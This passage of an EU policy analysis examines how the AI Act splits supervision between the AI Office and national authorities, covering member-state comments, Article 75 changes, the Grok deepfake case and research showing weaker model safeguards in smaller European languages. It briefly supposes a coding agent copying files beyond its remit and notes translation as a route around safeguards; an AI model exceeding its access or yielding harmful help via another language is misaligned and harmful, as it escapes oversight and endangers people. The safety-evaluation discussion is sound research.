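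Someone who knows how a country allocates school places, or what its judges may take into account, can likewise tell whether an AI recommendation is merely odd or breaks a rule.

National authorities also hear from other national bodies. An equality body in Lisbon might receive complaints against five employers without knowing that all five use the same software, and the authority that supervises those employers could make the connection. Article 77 of the AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights see the documents companies must keep under the Act. A proposed change would have required these bodies to send a reasoned request to the market surveillance authority instead of asking the company, and BEUC feared that the authority would become a gatekeeper. The AI Office takes that authority's place for a laboratory's own tool, so the Lisbon body would have had to send its request to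 Brussels.

According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion in January 2026 that welcomed the duty of active cooperation between the AI Office and national AI authorities, but asked for a clear role for data protection authorities too. Chatbots process a great deal of personal data, so the same facts will often matter under both AI and data protection law.

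Much of this local knowledge concerns the organisations that use AI, and national authorities still supervise nearly all of them. A Portuguese authority, for example, can examine how an employer uses a recruitment tool made by an AI laboratory. If it finds a problem, it can no longer investigate the laboratory itself and has to pass its findings to the central office.

### Does local knowledge help with frontier risks?

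Local knowledge adds almost nothing to oversight of biological or chemical weapons risks. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can do so in every member state, and finding that ability takes specialists and access to the model.

Cyberattacks are different because the victims are local. If attackers used an AI lab's model to break into hospitals in one country, that country's cybersecurity agency would probably see the pattern before the AI Office did. Poland made a similar point during the negotiations when it asked that the AI Office be required to coordinate with national and EU cybersecurity authorities. A national agency can be useful without powers under the AI Act, as long as it has a contact in Brussels.

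Users may also be the first to notice signs of a loss of control, for example if a firm in Tallinn finds that its coding agent has copied files it had no reason to touch. The firm could tell the laboratory, the AI Office or an Estonian authority, but no product rule requires it to report the incident unless it was using the agent for a high-risk purpose.

Local scrutiny matters most for manipulation. A chatbot might give slanted answers about one party in a Slovenian election, or repeat a rumour that only Slovenians would recognise as propaganda. An evaluator who tests the model mainly in English would not check for either. Manipulation is also the only frontier risk that the product rules for a general chatbot cover, so the AI Office could use a national authority's findings in a product case.

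### Are models less safe in smaller languages?

If a model's safeguards are weaker in some languages, testing only in English will miss the weakness. Several groups measured this in 2026 and found large gaps for some small and openly available models, and much smaller gaps for the best commercial ones.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models that accept speech. Fifty-two researchers from seven European institutions wrote harmful requests and recorded them in their own voices in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and another AI model graded the answers. The eight models gave unsafe answers 5.1% of the time in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Open models caused most of the gap. Voxtral, from the French laboratory Mistral, gave unsafe answers 28% of the time in Spanish and French, about 15 percentage points more than in English. The three commercial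 models, two versions of Gemini 3.1 and GPT-realtime-2, gave unsafe answers at most 3.1% of the time overall.

Those five languages are all widely spoken. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, went further and tested 12 European languages, with 1,400 harmful requests in each. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers at these rates:

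| Model | English | Average of six larger languages | Average of six smaller languages | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.6% | 2.0% | 18.5% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 3.3% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

The small model gave almost no harmful answers in English, but in Latvian it answered one request in three harmfully. The larger model's safety varied far less between the languages. AI models wrote the requests separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the questions, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the questions alone. The results may also be dated, since Llama 3.1 is from 2024.

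*Schützen* seems to be evidence against this. It tested 15 models on 3,978 questions per language, and most gave safe answers more than 95% of the time in both Bulgarian and German. Claude 3.7 scored 99.92% in each. The researchers concluded that safety training carries over well to a smaller language when the cultures share similar norms. They also reported that most models did worse on topics specific to one country, although the representative models in their breakdown gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of those questions.

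The high scores deserve little trust because an automatic classifier produced them. The classifier agreed with human judgements on 88% of 1,462 Bulgarian answers, but the other reported accuracy figures imply that humans judged about one answer in ten unsafe and that the classifier caught fewer than one in ten of those. It did a little better in German. The sample mixed strong and weak models, so Claude 3.7 may not have failed that often. Still, an office relying on automatic graders could miss many failures, particularly in smaller languages.

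People who speak a language have to check at least some of an AI model's answers in that language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test in which one AI model judged the answers of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and human annotators then checked its judgments. The AI Office could run similar tests in all 24 official EU languages, with national authorities supplying questions and graders.

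Companies' own reports won't fill the gap. Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models and found that only 8% reported any safety evaluation in languages other than English. The review covered only speech models, many of them small. Large laboratories may test more languages than they report, and the AI Office could find out by asking them.

If a model's safeguards are weaker in one language, everyone faces more frontier risk, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use a translation tool to ask in that language. Testing a model in Latvian protects people in Madrid as much as in Riga, so it belongs in the evaluation of the model, which the AI Office already controlled before 2026. For other risks, the largest gaps in safeguards between languages are in openly available models, which other firms build into their own products. National authorities supervise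 most of those products anyway.

### Who acted on Grok's sexualised images?

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also works inside his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to undress people in photos. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors among the people depicted, often from ordinary pictures they had posted online. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images sexualised children.

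European authorities responded within weeks, under four different kinds of law.

| When in 2026 | Authority | Law | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early January | Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Widened an existing investigation of X to cover Grok's images |
| Early January | Italian data protection authority | GDPR | Warned users of Grok and similar services that such images could be illegal |
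| Early January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
| January | Ofcom, the British regulator | Online Safety Act | Opened an investigation |
| Late January | European Commission | Digital Services Act | Opened formal proceedings |
| February | Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Opened an inquiry into X |

Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in the city in February.

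Nobody in the EU used the AI Act, because its ban on such images and the national powers to enforce its older prohibitions had not yet taken effect. If the scandal broke today, only the AI Office could enforce the Act, because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot and because Grok runs inside a very large platform. National authorities could still take all the steps in the table, because those steps, like Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, rest on other laws.

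The case is weak evidence that national authorities see more than Brussels does. The images were public, and users, journalists and campaigners found them before any regulator did. However, national authorities brought a wider range of powers, such as a prosecutor's power to search an office as part of a criminal case.

An earlier failure by the Commission shows what a central office can miss. X had to assess the risks of its service every year under the Digital Services Act. Vergnolle found that none of its three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The AI Office now has to start from these assessments when it examines AI inside large platforms. If a platform leaves out its chatbot, the office has to notice the omission itself, and a complaint forwarded by a national authority might alert it.

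In other respects, the Grok case favours a single supervisor. Grok comes in three variants, and Vergnolle had to work through corporate law to show that X should have included them in its risk reports. The AI Office would not need to settle that question, because the same-provider rule covers every version that xAI builds on its own model. It could also examine matters that no local authority would see from the outside, such as safety staffing. Vergnolle cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

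Neither arrangement has produced a quick result. In January xAI announced technical restrictions. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French news article, cited a Wired investigation that found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. On 3 December, more than ten months after the Commission opened its case, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome.

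### What governments asked for in February 2026

The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects written comments from 21 governments on a draft of the Digital Omnibus. Few opposed a stronger AI Office outright, but several wanted to limit its exclusive competence.

Estonia doubted that the draft was compatible with subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where Member States can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. It asked why national authorities would not be enough, and proposed limiting the AI Office to cases with cross-border aspects. This limit would have changed little for frontier products, because laboratories sell their chatbots in every Member State, but it would have mattered more for a tool that one company sells to schools in one country.

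Ireland urged caution about centralising more power until it was clear whether the division of work under the Digital Services Act had succeeded. For AI inside large platforms, it proposed that the AI Office should act only if the authority in the company's home country had not. Many of those platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authorities would often have had the first chance to act. Ireland's argument for waiting for evidence is still fair, and the Grok case doesn't settle it, because the case started quickly but had produced no decision after ten months.

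The Netherlands thought the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the field concerned, and might end up inspecting police or court premises. It expected the problem to grow, because smaller and smaller organisations would be able to train general-purpose models. A hospital group or ministry that did so would move its own systems out of national supervision. The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep jurisdiction over AI used in public benefits, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes. Austria also wanted sensitive areas to stay with national authorities, mainly because it doubted the AI Office's independence.

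Portugal asked how national authorities would receive reports made to the AI Office about serious incidents that affected one country, and whether those authorities would keep any role afterwards.

Sweden supported putting deployers under the AI Office when they belong to the same undertaking as the provider of the model and system. Without that rule, an AI lab that used its own recruitment tool to hire staff would have had one supervisor as the tool's maker and another as its user. Sweden also said that changes that affect national authorities this much would normally need a careful impact assessment, and it wanted those authorities to have a right to refuse requests for help that would disrupt their own work.

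Germany's comment is probably the most useful for frontier risks. Germany wanted the AI Office to supervise large platforms and the systems of companies whose models have systemic risk, except for Annex I products. It was sceptical about going further because responsibility would then depend on who developed the model rather than on how risky the system was. Under a rule like Germany's, the AI Office would have supervised the leading laboratories' chatbots, while a national authority would have supervised a small company's hiring tool built on its own modest model.

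### What the final law changed

| Government | Request | Result in the final Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Limit the AI Office to cross-border cases | Not adopted |
| Ireland | Let the home country act first on large platforms | Not adopted |
| Netherlands | Keep national competence in sensitive uses | Partly adopted |
| Portugal | Link incident reports to the country affected | Partly adopted |
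| Sweden | Include deployers in the same undertaking | Adopted |
| Sweden | Allow national authorities to refuse burdensome requests for help | Not adopted |
| Slovakia | Let national authorities raise concerns on their own initiative | Adopted, as reasoned requests |
| Poland | Involve national authorities when the AI Office examines public bodies' systems | Adopted |
| Germany | Exempt the financial sector | Adopted only for systems that financial institutions provide |

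The Dutch government got the exception for the administration of justice, but not the exceptions for public benefits or elections. If a laboratory sold cities a tool that decides who receives housing support, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory, and national authorities would supervise the cities.

The exception for police and border authorities appears to cite the wrong article. It covers their systems only where they fall under Article 74(6), which concerns finance. The rule on police and migration is Article 74(8), which Austria had cited in its proposal. Read literally, the exception would cover almost no systems that police forces build themselves. Legislators can hardly have meant that, but the AI Office or a court will have to deal with the wording.

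Three new paragraphs in the text that the European Commission publishes involve national authorities in the AI Office's cases. Article 75(1b) requires them to cooperate actively and give the help the AI Office needs, including with inspections on their territory. They may use their own powers to do so. The AI Office can therefore ask for local knowledge. A Slovak authority could suggest names for a CV test or find the employers that use a tool. But the duty does not require the AI Office to ask. National authorities also lack the right of refusal that Sweden wanted, so one large case could overturn a small authority's plans for the year.

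Under Article 75(1c), the relevant market surveillance authority must assist the AI Office when an investigation involves access to a public authority's data or AI system. This partly addresses the Dutch and Polish concern that Brussels officials could look through a ministry's files alone, but it does not give the national authority the power to stop them.

Article 75(1d) requires the AI Office to notify the national authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls a product on that authority's market. The February draft said that the AI Office "may" consult national authorities more generally. The final text says "shall", but only "where appropriate". Advance notice could help a country prepare if, for example, its schools relied on a chatbot that was about to be withdrawn. But the notice comes at the end of a case, when the AI Office has already decided what the problem is. Local knowledge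 would be more useful at the start, which is why Ireland wanted the AI Office to consult national authorities before opening an investigation.

### Where incident reports go

Article 75(1a) only partly resolves the question Portugal raised. The AI Office has to forward incident reports only to the country where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be where people were harmed. If most American laboratories choose the same country for their representatives, that country's authority will receive reports from all over the EU, about people it doesn't supervise and in languages its staff may not read.

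National bodies may also learn of some incidents through the Act's ordinary reporting rules, most of which Article 75(1a) applies with the necessary changes. One of these rules requires an authority that receives a report of a fundamental rights breach to inform the national bodies that protect those rights. If this rule binds the AI Office, an equality body in the affected country could learn of a discriminatory recruitment tool. The text doesn't specify which country's bodies the AI Office would have to inform.

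The AI Office could easily close this gap by also sending each report to the country where the incident happened. Article 75(1a) does not prevent this, and the Office could announce now that it will always do so. The duty to report these incidents begins with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, which leaves a year to set up the procedure.
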